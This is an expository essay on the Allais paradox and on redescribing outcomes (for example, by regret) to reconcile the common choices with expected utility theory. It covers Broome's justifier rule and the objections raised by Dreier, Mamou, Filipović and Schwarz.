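# Redescribing outcomes to answer the Allais paradox: Broome and the debate over when outcomes differ

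## The Allais choices and how redescribing one outcome removes the conflict

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which a common pattern of preference conflicts with expected utility theory, the theory that a rational person ranks options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. The French economist Maurice Allais published it in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953), as part of a critique of what he called the American school. Some readers have concluded that the theory is wrong, and others that the choices are mistaken. Redescription, which some authors call reindividuation, is a way to keep both the theory and the choices. Its defenders argue that winning nothing after turning down a sure prize is a different outcome from winning nothing when no sure prize was available, and that the conflict disappears once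 the descriptions of the choices include this difference. The philosopher John Broome defended a version of redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991), together with a rule for when two outcomes count as different.

### The two choices

Allais imagined a person who chooses twice. The prizes are in millions of French francs.

In the first choice the options are:

- Safe 1: 100 for certain.
- Risky 1: 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

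In the second they are:

- Safe 2: 100 with probability 0.11, and nothing with probability 0.89.
- Risky 2: 500 with probability 0.10, and nothing with probability 0.90.

Many people choose Safe 1 and then Risky 2. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) say in *Counterfactual Desirability* that repeated experiments have confirmed this pattern. Their version of the choices has a sure prize of £2,400 and a risky one of £2,500.

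An urn with 100 numbered balls, each equally likely to come out, can run all four gambles:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky 1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Safe 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of the table is a prospect, an option that assigns an outcome to each way the uncertainty may turn out. An outcome is what the person ends up with, described as finely as the theory allows. This table describes outcomes only by amount of money. Utility is a number assigned to each outcome, and a prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

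Expected utility theorists prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks prospects as if by expected utility, so they need not assume that people have such numbers in their heads. In the version that descends from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the preferences are between lotteries, which attach probabilities directly to outcomes. The condition that matters here is independence, which requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. If someone prefers p to q, then for any lottery r they must also prefer a 30 per cent chance of p with a 70 per cent chance of r to a 30 per cent chance of q with a 70 per cent chance of r.

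The American statistician Leonard Savage worked instead with states of the world, such as which ball comes out. Under his sure-thing principle, the counterpart to independence, a preference between two prospects does not depend on states in which both give the same outcome. Savage introduced the idea in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans were sure to win the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrats were sure to win, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Independence is a condition on probabilities of outcomes, while the sure-thing principle is a condition on outcomes state by state, and the two are not mathematically equivalent. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, complain that philosophers habitually treat them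 as the same, though they do so themselves when discussing the ball table.

### Why no utilities for money fit

Write u(100) for the utility of winning 100 million, and so on. If the person prefers Safe 1 to Risky 1, expected utility theory requires

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

If the same person prefers Risky 2 to Safe 2, the theory requires

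0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Even a strong dislike of risk, with utility hardly rising between 100 and 500 million, would not remove the contradiction, because it would favour the safer option both times.

This shows a clash with the theory as a whole. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, traces it to independence using an auxiliary lottery, L, which gives 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Safe 1 is then an 11 per cent chance of 100 mixed with an 89 per cent chance of 100, and Risky 1 is an 11 per cent chance of L mixed with the same 89 per cent chance of 100. By independence, someone who prefers Safe 1 must prefer 100 to L. The second choice is between an 11 per cent chance of 100 and an 11 per cent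 chance of L, each mixed with an 89 per cent chance of nothing, so someone who prefers Risky 2 must prefer L to 100. The argument also assumes that a person treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities.

The sure-thing principle leads to the same conclusion more directly. On balls 12–100, the two options in each choice have the same outcome, 100 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so under the principle those balls should not affect the choice. On the remaining balls, Safe 1 has the same outcomes as Safe 2, and Risky 1 has the same outcomes as Risky 2. So a person who takes Safe 1 should take Safe 2.

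### Allais's defence and Savage's change of mind

Allais thought the common pair of choices reasonable. Mongin argues at length that Allais meant the example as a claim about "the rational man", whereas later economists read it as a finding about how people behave. Baccelli and Mongin set out two reasons Allais gave, one of which is certainty. Safe 1 guarantees a large sum, and a prudent person may refuse to put that sum at risk, however small the chance of ending with nothing. In the second choice, neither option guarantees a prize. The chances of winning nothing are nearly equal, 0.89 and 0.90, but one prize is much larger, so the person chooses the option with the larger prize.

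Allais's other reason is more abstract, and Baccelli and Mongin think it goes deeper. The risky option in each choice has an extra 1 per cent chance of nothing, from ball 11. In Risky 1 this is the only chance of nothing, and all the other balls give large prizes. In Risky 2 it is added to an 89 per cent chance of nothing, where it matters much less. On this view the value of a chance depends on the other chances in the gamble, which independence rules out.

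Allais put the two choices to Savage over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and Savage's answers violated his own axiom (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*). In the book, Savage admitted giving these answers and still feeling drawn to them, but he revised one. He started from a table of 100 lottery tickets much like the one above, with prizes in dollars. He reasoned that if one of tickets 12–100 comes up, it makes no difference which gamble one has taken. On the first eleven tickets, the two situations are "exactly parallel", because in both the choice is whether to give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. Savage would not give it up, so he concluded that the safe option was right both times and that his earlier preference for Risky 2 had been an error.

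Savage explained how a preference can be an error with the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man feels that a radio would add only a trifle to the bill, until he reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. The comparison is apt, but it does not settle which preference should change. Dietrich and colleagues point out that stating the gambles as total probabilities makes it natural to compare 0.90 with 0.89, whereas the ticket table makes it natural to compare 0.01 with zero, and that Savage never explained why the second comparison is correct and the first mistaken. Savage did say that anyone who still held the common pair of preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the sure-thing principle.

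### Splitting the outcome on ball 11

Redescription offers that person another way out, by denying that the two situations are parallel on the first eleven balls. Suppose ball 11 comes up. Someone who took Risky 1 has nothing, and would have had 100 million for certain by choosing otherwise. Someone who took Risky 2 also has nothing. That person too would have won 100 million on ball 11 with the safer option, but the safer option would very probably have paid nothing as well, so there is less to reproach oneself with. If the difference matters to the person choosing, the table should show it:

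| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky 1 | 500 | nothing, having turned down a sure 100 | 100 |
| Safe 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 500 | nothing | 0 |

The sure-thing principle links the two choices only if Risky 1 and Risky 2 have the same outcomes on balls 1–11. They no longer do, so this pair of choices cannot violate the principle. The derivation from independence fails for the same reason. The lottery L inside Risky 1 now has a different losing outcome from the L inside Risky 2, so a person can consistently prefer 100 million to one and not to the other.

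Economists have also redescribed outcomes to answer the paradox. David Bell's 1982 paper *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* explores the possibility that expected utility theory only appears to fail, because money alone does not fully describe what people receive. Megiddo (2011), in *Reexamination of Allais' Paradox, Prospect Theory, and Expected Utility Theory*, holds that experiments do not contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if the set of outcomes is constructed properly, allowing for regret and surprise.

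Removing the contradiction produces the common pair of choices only if the utilities have suitable values, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so let u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and suppose that u(500) = 1.2. Without regret, Risky 1 has an expected utility of 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.01, against 1 for Safe 1. Risky 2 has 0.12, against 0.11 for Safe 2, so the risky option has the higher expected utility in both choices.

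Now suppose regret lowers the utility of drawing ball 11 in Risky 1 by r. The expected utility of Risky 1 falls to 1.01 − 0.01r, which is less than 1 only if r is greater than 1. The utility of winning nothing after refusing the sure prize must then be further below that of plain nothing than the utility of 100 million is above it.

The requirement depends heavily on how much better 500 million is than 100 million. In general r must exceed 10 u(500) − 11:

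| u(500) | Risky 1 without regret (Safe 1 = 1) | Risky 2 (Safe 2 = 0.11) | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 1.001 | 0.111 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.20 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 39 |

With u(500) = 1.11, a modest regret is enough to explain the common pair. At 1.1 or below, Risky 2 no longer beats Safe 2, so the common pair no longer follows. For someone who values 500 million at twice 100 million, the regret has to be nine times as large as the value of the 100 million, because it has only a one in a hundred chance of occurring. Modest regret therefore explains the common pair only in people for whom the extra 400 million is worth little. The calculation also assigns regret to a single ball, which the formal theories of regret do not do.

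### Early doubts

Savage saw both the appeal and the danger of redescribing outcomes before anyone applied the approach to Allais's example. A pilot who risks death in a stunt, apparently for nothing, seems to violate the theory. The stunt makes sense as advertising if he needs to convince colleagues of his courage. The explanation still works, but is less convincing, if he only needs to prove his courage to himself. Savage thought some reinterpretations were quite acceptable and others so strained that they would save the theory only by making it tautological, and he saw no firm rule for telling them apart.

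The decision theorist Howard Raiffa set out the regret reply to Allais in 1968 without endorsing it. Baccelli and Mongin quote his complaint that, because of the reply's flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky, who also considered a reply in terms of regret, objected more sharply in 1975. He wrote that without constraints, one can always interpret the consequences so as to satisfy the axioms, and the theory then "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

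The ball table shows this. Suppose someone chooses Risky 1 and then Safe 2. This is the reverse of the common pair and is just as incompatible with expected utility theory when outcomes are sums of money. Neither of Allais's reasons supports it. But the reverse pair also maximises expected utility if u(500) is 1.2 and the utility of ball 11's outcome is reduced by more than 1 in Risky 2 instead of Risky 1. The other two combinations already satisfy the sure-thing principle, so if outcomes could be relabelled without limit, no pair of answers to Allais's two questions would violate it.

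## Broome's rule for when two outcomes count as different

Broome answered the emptiness objection by limiting redescription. Under his rule, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He set out this rule in chapter 5 of *Weighing Goods* and used it two years later, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), against a popular view of rationality. His main example concerns transitivity, which is a simpler axiom than the sure-thing principle and harder to give up. Transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, to prefer A to C. Filipović (2024) points out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that most theories of rational choice include transitivity. Dropping independence in response to Allais would therefore not by itself avoid the problem of redescription.

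### Maurice and the two ways of staying at home

In Broome's example, a man called Maurice chooses to stay at home rather than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, since a trip to Rome is cultured. He therefore prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home, which violates transitivity.

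Each preference has an intelligible reason behind it, and redescription can make them consistent. Staying at home after turning down Rome is merely restful, but staying at home after turning down the mountains is also cowardly. If these are two outcomes, Maurice's ranking from best to worst is:

1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

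That cycle is gone, but similar ones can arise whenever a consideration matters in some pairings and not in others. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host gets the one left. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one to be polite.

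### The same move works on any cycle

Herb, an investor in Filipović's example, is much less sympathetic. His only aim is a good return, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He has no view about the companies that would explain this. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and likes it when the alternative is Renault. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" puts the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom, as with Maurice's home.

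This manoeuvre works whatever the options are. Suppose every outcome's description includes the alternative that the person turned down. Each outcome then occurs in only one pairwise choice. Transitivity constrains people by linking two preferences through a shared item, such as the B in "A over B" and "B over C". Since no two choices now share an outcome, any cycle of preferences is consistent with transitivity.

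With the new labels, the sure-thing principle also has nothing to apply to. It tells people to ignore states where the options have the same outcome, and now they don't have the same outcome on any ball. In the ball table for Allais's first choice, Safe 1 and Risky 1 both pay 100 million on balls 12–100, but the outcome of Safe 1 is now "100 million, having turned down Risky 1" and that of Risky 1 is "100 million, having turned down Safe 1".

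### Justifiers and required indifference

Broome uses the word "justifier" for a difference between two outcomes that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He described two ways of using justifiers to limit redescription. Under the principle of individuation by justifiers, outcomes are different if and only if a justifier separates them. Under the rational requirement of indifference, people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between any two that no justifier separates.

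Suppose that no justifier separates Herb's two ways of buying Fiat. The principle of individuation then makes them a single outcome, so the original cycle stands and Herb violates transitivity. Under the requirement of indifference they remain two outcomes, but he may not prefer either to the other. Yet he ranks Fiat instead of Renault above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above Fiat instead of Volkswagen. Transitivity therefore requires him to prefer the first way of buying Fiat to the second, so he cannot satisfy both transitivity and the requirement of indifference. Herb is irrational on either approach, which is why Broome treats the two as one condition in effect. In the passage that Filipović quotes, Broome calls a justifier "simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference". Under the principle of individuation, the fault lies in the pattern of Herb's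 preferences, whereas under the requirement of indifference it lies in a single preference.

Johan Gustafsson adopted a similar rule in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Under his rule, outcomes x and y are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between the sure prospects of x and y. A sure prospect gives the same outcome however the uncertainty turns out, so attitudes to risk cannot affect the comparison. But it is hard to see what the sure prospect of "nothing, having gambled and lost" would be, since someone who is certain to lose is not really gambling. Savage's theory faces a similar difficulty. As Filipović notes, it relies on acts that lead to the same outcome in every state, and people can rarely choose such acts in real life.

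Accounts of Broome's verdict on Maurice differ. Filipović, citing both the book and the 1993 paper, reports that for Broome, Maurice has a justifier if staying at home really would be cowardly. Mamou says that Broome initially suspends judgement about whether Maurice is rational, which is compatible with this conditional verdict. But Mamou adds that the two ways of staying at home are identical under the principle of individuation. That would follow only if cowardice were not a justifier, and on Filipović's account Broome allows that it can be one.

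The condition that staying at home "really would be" cowardly is hard to reconcile with Broome's later work. *Rationality versus Normativity* (2021) argues that how rational people are depends only on their minds, according to Broome's summary in *Publications to 5 July 2023* (Broome 2023). But whether a refusal is cowardly depends partly on things outside Maurice's mind, such as how dangerous the climb is. Anyone who accepts both the rule and this view of rationality would have to say that Maurice needs only to believe that staying at home is cowardly. That would make the rule more permissive, since people can believe many different things about the options they reject.

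### Why a moderate Humean cannot use the rule

David Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not being irrational. In the 1993 paper, Broome calls someone an extreme Humean if they think no preferences are irrational, even in combination. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational in itself, but thinks some combinations are. Most decision theorists' axioms express this moderate view, because they restrict how preferences can be combined without specifying what anyone should want.

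Broome argued that the moderate Humean's position is unstable. Without some limit on redescription, the axioms would forbid nothing. But the requirement of indifference rules out particular preferences, such as preferring one way of buying Fiat to the other, whatever else the person prefers, and a Humean cannot accept that. Applying the principle of individuation also requires first deciding which preferences are rational, which the Humean refuses to do. The principle may look more acceptable than the requirement because it seems to be only a rule for describing outcomes.

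Without either limit, transitivity still applies to the finely described outcomes, but it no longer restricts what people choose. Maurice prefers home, having turned down Rome, to Rome itself, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering. Transitivity therefore requires him to prefer home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is one of his two options, staying at home means having turned down mountaineering, not Rome. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could actually have to choose between the two things. The preference that transitivity requires of Maurice is not practical, and the same is true for anyone else whose cyclic preferences are removed by relabelling the outcomes. One can always suppose that such people have whatever non-practical preferences consistency requires.

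Broome concluded that even a moderate Humean must let rationality permit "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever", which in practice is the extreme position. Mamou also quotes Broome's claim that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

The argument also applies to a constraint on means and ends that moderate Humeans recognise. As Broome states it, someone who prefers the result of action A to the result of action B, and has no intrinsic preference between the actions, cannot rationally prefer B to A. The proviso about intrinsic preference allows the same escape as redescription, because a person who chooses B can always claim to value doing B for its own sake, and a Humean has no grounds for calling that preference irrational.

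### Applying the rule to the two zeros

In Allais's example, a person can win nothing on ball 11 either after turning down a sure 100 million or without having done so. If regret makes it rational to prefer the second, then a justifier separates the two, they are different outcomes, and the common pair of choices does not violate the sure-thing principle. If no justifier separates them, they are the same outcome and the common pair is irrational. The requirement of indifference gives the same result. Without a justifier, both ways of winning nothing must have equal utility, so the utility lost to regret in the earlier calculation is zero and no utilities for the prizes can produce the common pair.

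The rule therefore gives a conditional answer, and Broome's view of goodness helps show when the condition holds. On Filipović's account, Broome thinks a fact can be a justifier if it changes how good an outcome is. He rejects redescription in a case where comparing an outcome with different alternatives brings different considerations to mind but leaves the outcome no better or worse. By this standard, someone who would suffer after losing with Risky 1 has a strong case for distinguishing the zeros, because suffering makes an outcome worse. That case is not available to someone who would not suffer and only thinks about the loss differently because a sure prize was available. The same two choices could then be rational for one person and irrational for another.

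Broome's rule does little to support Allais's own defense of the common pair, which appealed to the value of certainty and the way chances combine within a gamble. These are features of whole prospects, and neither makes winning nothing on ball 11 a worse experience. People who choose as Allais recommended, for his reasons and without expecting regret, would still violate the sure-thing principle under Broome's rule.

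The rule restores some content to the axioms. Choosing Risky 1 and then Safe 2 is irrational unless something makes winning nothing worse with Risky 2 than with Risky 1, and ordinary regret would have the opposite effect. But the rule determines only whether a preference between the two outcomes of winning nothing is allowed, not how strong it may be. Once regret can justify such a preference, the rule's wording does not exclude even the enormous regret that someone who values 500 million far above 100 million would need for the common pair of choices to satisfy the axioms.

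### What makes something a justifier

In 2009 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that it is hard to find an independent basis for the idea of rationality in Broome's rule. Filipović develops this objection with a variation on Maurice. This Maurice chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he knows that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after refusing to go and see them. He would not watch one about Rome, so he would feel silly at home only if he had turned down mountaineering. It is unclear whether feeling silly is a justifier. To judge whether Maurice's preference is rational, we need to know whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse. But Filipović argues that to know this, we must already have decided whether Maurice can rationally treat staying at home after turning down mountaineering as different from staying at home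 after turning down Rome. Filipović suspects, without much confidence, that Broome would reject this redescription, and takes this uncertainty as evidence that the rule is unclear.

Broome's best reply is that the goodness of outcomes determines which preferences are rational. An evening spent feeling foolish is worse, whether or not the feeling is reasonable, so it is rational to prefer an evening without it. This avoids circularity if we can judge how good an outcome is without first asking which preferences are rational. The reply also explains why rational preferences should be transitive once outcomes are properly described. Broome holds that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, so preferences that follow goodness will be transitive too. Filipović is unconvinced because the transitivity of goodness seems much less secure than the law of non-contradiction. Even if it is a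 truth of logic, it may constrain only what people should believe, not what they should choose.

The larger difficulty is that this reply seems to make Herb rational too. If silliness counts because it is unpleasant, then Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen should also count, provided that he would really suffer. Filipović argues that Broome would need a list of rationally permitted feelings to tell the cases apart. Broome could do without a list by accepting that a Herb who really suffers is rational. Transitivity would still rule out cycles that come from carelessness or confusion, but it would forbid a good deal less than it first appeared to. If Broome wants to exclude Herb, he needs a theory of which feelings matter, and that theory would probably have to vary with circumstances, since what counts as cowardly differs from one culture to another. Filipović concludes that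 two people with the same preferences and the same reasoning could differ in rationality because of where they live. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks rationality is only consistency, but Broome had already rejected that view.

Baccelli and Mongin object instead that "rational" in the rule has two possible meanings. In the thin sense, a preference is rational if it fits the person's other preferences and beliefs, and in the thick sense it must also be defensible in its own right. Their example is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The thin sense requires only that a norm of politeness would make sense of the guest's choices, while the thick sense also requires politeness to be appropriate in that situation. Most decision theorists use the thin sense, and Baccelli and Mongin would reword the rule to match. But Broome needs the thick sense. Herb's preference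 for one way of buying Fiat over the other fits his other preferences, so the thin sense would allow it and the emptiness objection would return.

### Reasons the person did not have

James Dreier argued in *Rational Preference* (1996) that people are not rational just because their preferences could be justified. When someone's preferences seem to break an axiom, a theorist may be able to make them consistent by attributing a further, unusual preference to that person. But, as Dreier put it, "the apparent violation might not be a result of any such unusual preference". Someone might choose Safe 1 and Risky 2 without thinking about regret, only because 0.89 and 0.90 look almost the same, and then it seems irrelevant that regret could have justified the choices.

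If this person would not feel regret either, Broome can agree. The outcomes contain no difference in feeling, so regret cannot separate them. Maurice is a harder case if staying at home really would be cowardly, but he does not care about cowardice and has never noticed that his preferences form a cycle. A justifier is available, so the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, but this does not excuse him. Since he does not care about cowardice, he is indifferent between them. Yet his other preferences put one at the top of his ranking and the other at the bottom, so he still violates transitivity. The rule determines which distinctions a person may draw, and the person's preferences must then fit those distinctions.

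This reply works only if people have real preferences between outcomes they could never choose between, the idea on which Dreier built his own account. Without such preferences, a theorist could attribute to Maurice whatever preferences would make him consistent, and Dreier's objection would succeed. Baccelli and Mongin accept the objection but still find a limited use for justifiers when evidence about a person's attitudes is hard to get. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines it when the acquaintance also offers cocaine, and the reason is obvious enough to assume without asking.

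### Acting on an irrational desire

Schwarz objects to the way Broome and Gustafsson classify mistakes. Suppose someone prefers banknotes with even serial numbers and would pay 10p to swap an odd-numbered £10 note for an even-numbered one, but rationality requires indifference between the notes. Under both Broome's principle of individuation and Gustafsson's version, the two notes are then the same outcome, so no utility function can give one a higher value than the other. The person seems to be paying 10p for nothing, and the payment violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks this misdescribes the case, because the desire for even numbers may be irrational, but paying 10p is a sensible way to satisfy it.

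Broome can answer by relying on the requirement of indifference instead. The two notes are then different outcomes, and the person's utility function can give the even-numbered one a higher value. The payment maximises expected utility, but the preference behind it violates the separate requirement of indifference. The fault is then in the desire, as Schwarz wants. This answer is not available on Gustafsson's version, where required indifference determines which outcomes are the same.

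Broome and Schwarz would still disagree about what expected utility theory can do without the extra requirement. Broome thinks a theory of rational preference has failed if it permits every pattern of practical preferences. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can be made to fit the theory and sees nothing wrong with that.

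## Other rules for telling outcomes apart, and the case for having none

Broome's limit on redescription depends on what it is rational to prefer. Most alternatives depend instead on what the person choosing actually prefers, wants or cares about, so a moderate Humean can accept them. Herb, the investor with cyclic preferences among car shares, is a good test of each alternative because his preferences look foolish but reflect strong feelings.

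### Preferences the person really has

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak drew from Dreier's work the rule that two outcomes are different if and only if the person actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin quote this rule. Dreier wrote in *Rational Preference* that Humeanism has "very strong attractions", and according to Mamou, he thought Broome's rule constrained people too much.

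It is hard to find out whether someone has a preference that no choice could ever reveal. Maurice's case turns on whether he prefers being at home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. Dreier thought that Maurice could find out by imagining that staying at home was not cowardly and asking himself whether he would then rather be at home or in the mountains. If he would rather be at home, he has the preference. If he would still rather climb, his preferences violate transitivity even after the redescription.

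The Allais chooser must also imagine the choice, because nobody can actually choose between plain nothing and nothing after turning down a sure 100 million. Preferring plain nothing makes the two outcomes different under Dreier's rule, but the common pair of choices also requires that preference to be strong enough. Imaginary gambles can measure its strength. Suppose, as before, that plain nothing has utility 0 and 100 million has utility 1. If 500 million has utility 1.2, regret must lower utility by more than 1. The person must then prefer plain nothing for certain to a coin toss between 100 million and nothing with regret, since the toss has an expected utility below 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If 500 million has utility 2, regret must lower utility by more than 9, and the person must prefer plain nothing to a 90 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of nothing with regret.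 Few people are likely to have that preference, so someone who would feel real regret after losing could still fail the test.

Mamou objects to Dreier's test with two variations on Maurice. Mauricette has the same three preferences for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome, because in Rome she would feel homesick knowing she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she would probably rather ski than stay at home having turned down Rome. Mamou concludes people can fail the test and still be rational. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that her relief at escaping homesickness makes staying at home, having turned down Rome, better than skiing. She passes the test, but because of a preference that does not explain her cycle,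 so Mamou thinks passing does not establish rationality either.

Both examples concern the wrong outcome. Mauricette needs to split Rome, because that is the outcome that changes with the alternative. Transitivity then requires her to prefer Rome (having turned down mountaineering) to home, and mountaineering to Rome (having turned down home). Nothing in her story suggests that she lacks these preferences.

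Mamou expects Dreier to extend the test to all such preferences, and replies that people would then have too much to check. The number of pairs does grow quickly. With three options, labelling each outcome with the rejected alternative gives six outcomes and fifteen pairs, only three of which are possible choices. With ten options there are 4,005 pairs, of which 45 are possible choices. But people can have consistent preferences without checking them all, so this is mainly a problem for anyone trying to prove that a particular person is rational.

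Herb is a more serious problem because he passes the test. It is easy to believe that he prefers getting a Fiat instead of a Renault to getting a Volkswagen, and also to getting a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen. Filipović grants that people have such preferences, but says Herb's choices are still circular. Dreier answers that whether a preference is rational depends on the person's other preferences. Someone who made Herb's choices without his feelings would fail the test, so transitivity still has some content.

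### Properties the person wants or wants to avoid

Philip Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, based his account on the properties that make people want things. In Mamou's example, John wants to see a film tonight because it would entertain him, but is put off because going would disappoint his mother, who hoped for his company. According to Mamou, Pettit concluded that decision theory is incomplete because it starts from people's attitudes to outcomes without settling when two outcomes are the same, and that everyday psychology had to supply the answer. In Buchak's version of the rule, two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a property that the person wants or wants to avoid.

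The two zeros in Allais's example are then different outcomes for anyone who wants to avoid having thrown away a sure fortune. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this rule is independent of the one about actual preferences, because the properties people want are their reasons for preferring one outcome to another. The two rules can give different results when properties cancel out. A person might dread having thrown away a sure 100 million but take equal pride in having dared to gamble. That person is indifferent between the zeros, although the zeros differ in two properties that matter. But distinguishing the zeros in this case does not help to explain the Allais choices, because outcomes have the same utility when a person is indifferent between them.

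Herb wants to avoid buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, so this rule also lets him treat that purchase as a separate outcome. If the rule banned properties that merely mention the alternative, Herb could cite one that doesn't. Filipović imagines a Herb who expects Italian car shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Fiat is Italian whatever the alternative is, but this matters to Herb only when the alternative is German.

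### Completing the description first

Mamou would leave the question to a separate theory of representation, which does not yet exist. Anyone who describes a decision problem assumes that the description includes everything the person cares about. A textbook bet on the colour of a ball, for example, assumes that the person cares about the money and not the colour. If Allais's table of money prizes includes everything that matters to the person, the common pair is irrational. If the person also cares about having turned down a sure prize, the table is incomplete, and the common pair may be rational under a complete description. The two descriptions cannot both be complete, and Mamou wants the theory of representation to determine which one is right before decision theory begins.

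Mamou separates the two theories because a bad choice can come from bad reasoning or from a bad description, and a theorist who judged both at once could always blame the description. His example is the Asian disease problem, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certain death of 400. Theorists traditionally call these answers inconsistent because the numbers of deaths are the same in both versions. He points out that they are assuming "being saved" and "not dying" mean the same to the people answering.

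Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory might seem to make a separate theory unnecessary. Its preferences are between propositions, and the value of a broad proposition is the average of the values of the narrower ones it covers, weighted by their probabilities:

V(nothing) = P(regret | nothing) × V(nothing with regret) + P(no regret | nothing) × V(nothing without regret).

The result is the same however finely one divides the proposition. But Mamou argues that Maurice would still have to decide whether "staying at home" captures what he is choosing, and the same applies to Allais. On the regret account, losing with Risky 1 always involves regret, while losing with Risky 2 does not. The formula relates the values of broad and narrow descriptions, but it cannot show whether a person values the two kinds of loss differently.

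Mamou thinks his division of labour also defends the moderate Humean, who requires consistency within a given description and need not say which descriptions are acceptable. But he admits that the argument against Humeans may arise again in the theory of representation. Filipović uses Herb to show how. For Herb, a complete description would include both ways of buying Fiat. If the theory of representation follows Herb's concerns, he is rational. If it overrides them, that theory alone excludes him as irrational, and the assumption that descriptions are complete plays no part.

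### No restriction at all

Schwarz thinks the dispute is largely verbal, because economists and philosophers mean different things by utility. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they assign utility to material goods and need a theory that rules out many kinds of behaviour. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goals in the light of information. Their utility function represents everything a person ultimately cares about, including politeness, fairness and regret.

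An outcome must then include all of these things, and Schwarz mentions two ways to ensure this. An outcome could be a complete possible world, containing everything that would be true if the person chose the option. Or, following the philosopher David Lewis, an outcome could group all the possibilities that the person values equally. On this second approach, two outcomes are different exactly when the person prefers one to the other, which is the rule Buchak found in Dreier.

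On this view, if someone cares about having turned down a sure prize, winning nothing after turning one down is a different outcome from winning nothing otherwise. The outcomes don't need to be redescribed, because the table of money prizes never described them fully. Herb acts sensibly on his desires, though the desires may be silly.

Schwarz accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory, because one can always imagine a person whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. To criticise anyone's choices, we must first know what they want. In an earlier post, Schwarz rejected economists' utility functions as a guide to people's true values, but admitted that he knew of no good way to find those values. The disagreement with Allais is also more than verbal. Allais was not trying to derive laws of demand, and his reasons for the common pair did not depend on valuing the two zeros differently.

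### Why Herb keeps passing

Filipović explains Herb's success with a dilemma. If a person's own concerns determine both which outcomes are different and how good each one is, the rules permit too much. Anyone who ranks Fiat in two different places usually has a reason for doing so, and that reason also justifies treating Fiat as two outcomes. Broome's rule and others imposed from outside can exclude Herb, but only by requiring him not to value a difference that he does value. Consistency cannot explain why he should comply, so these rules need a further theory of what is worth caring about.

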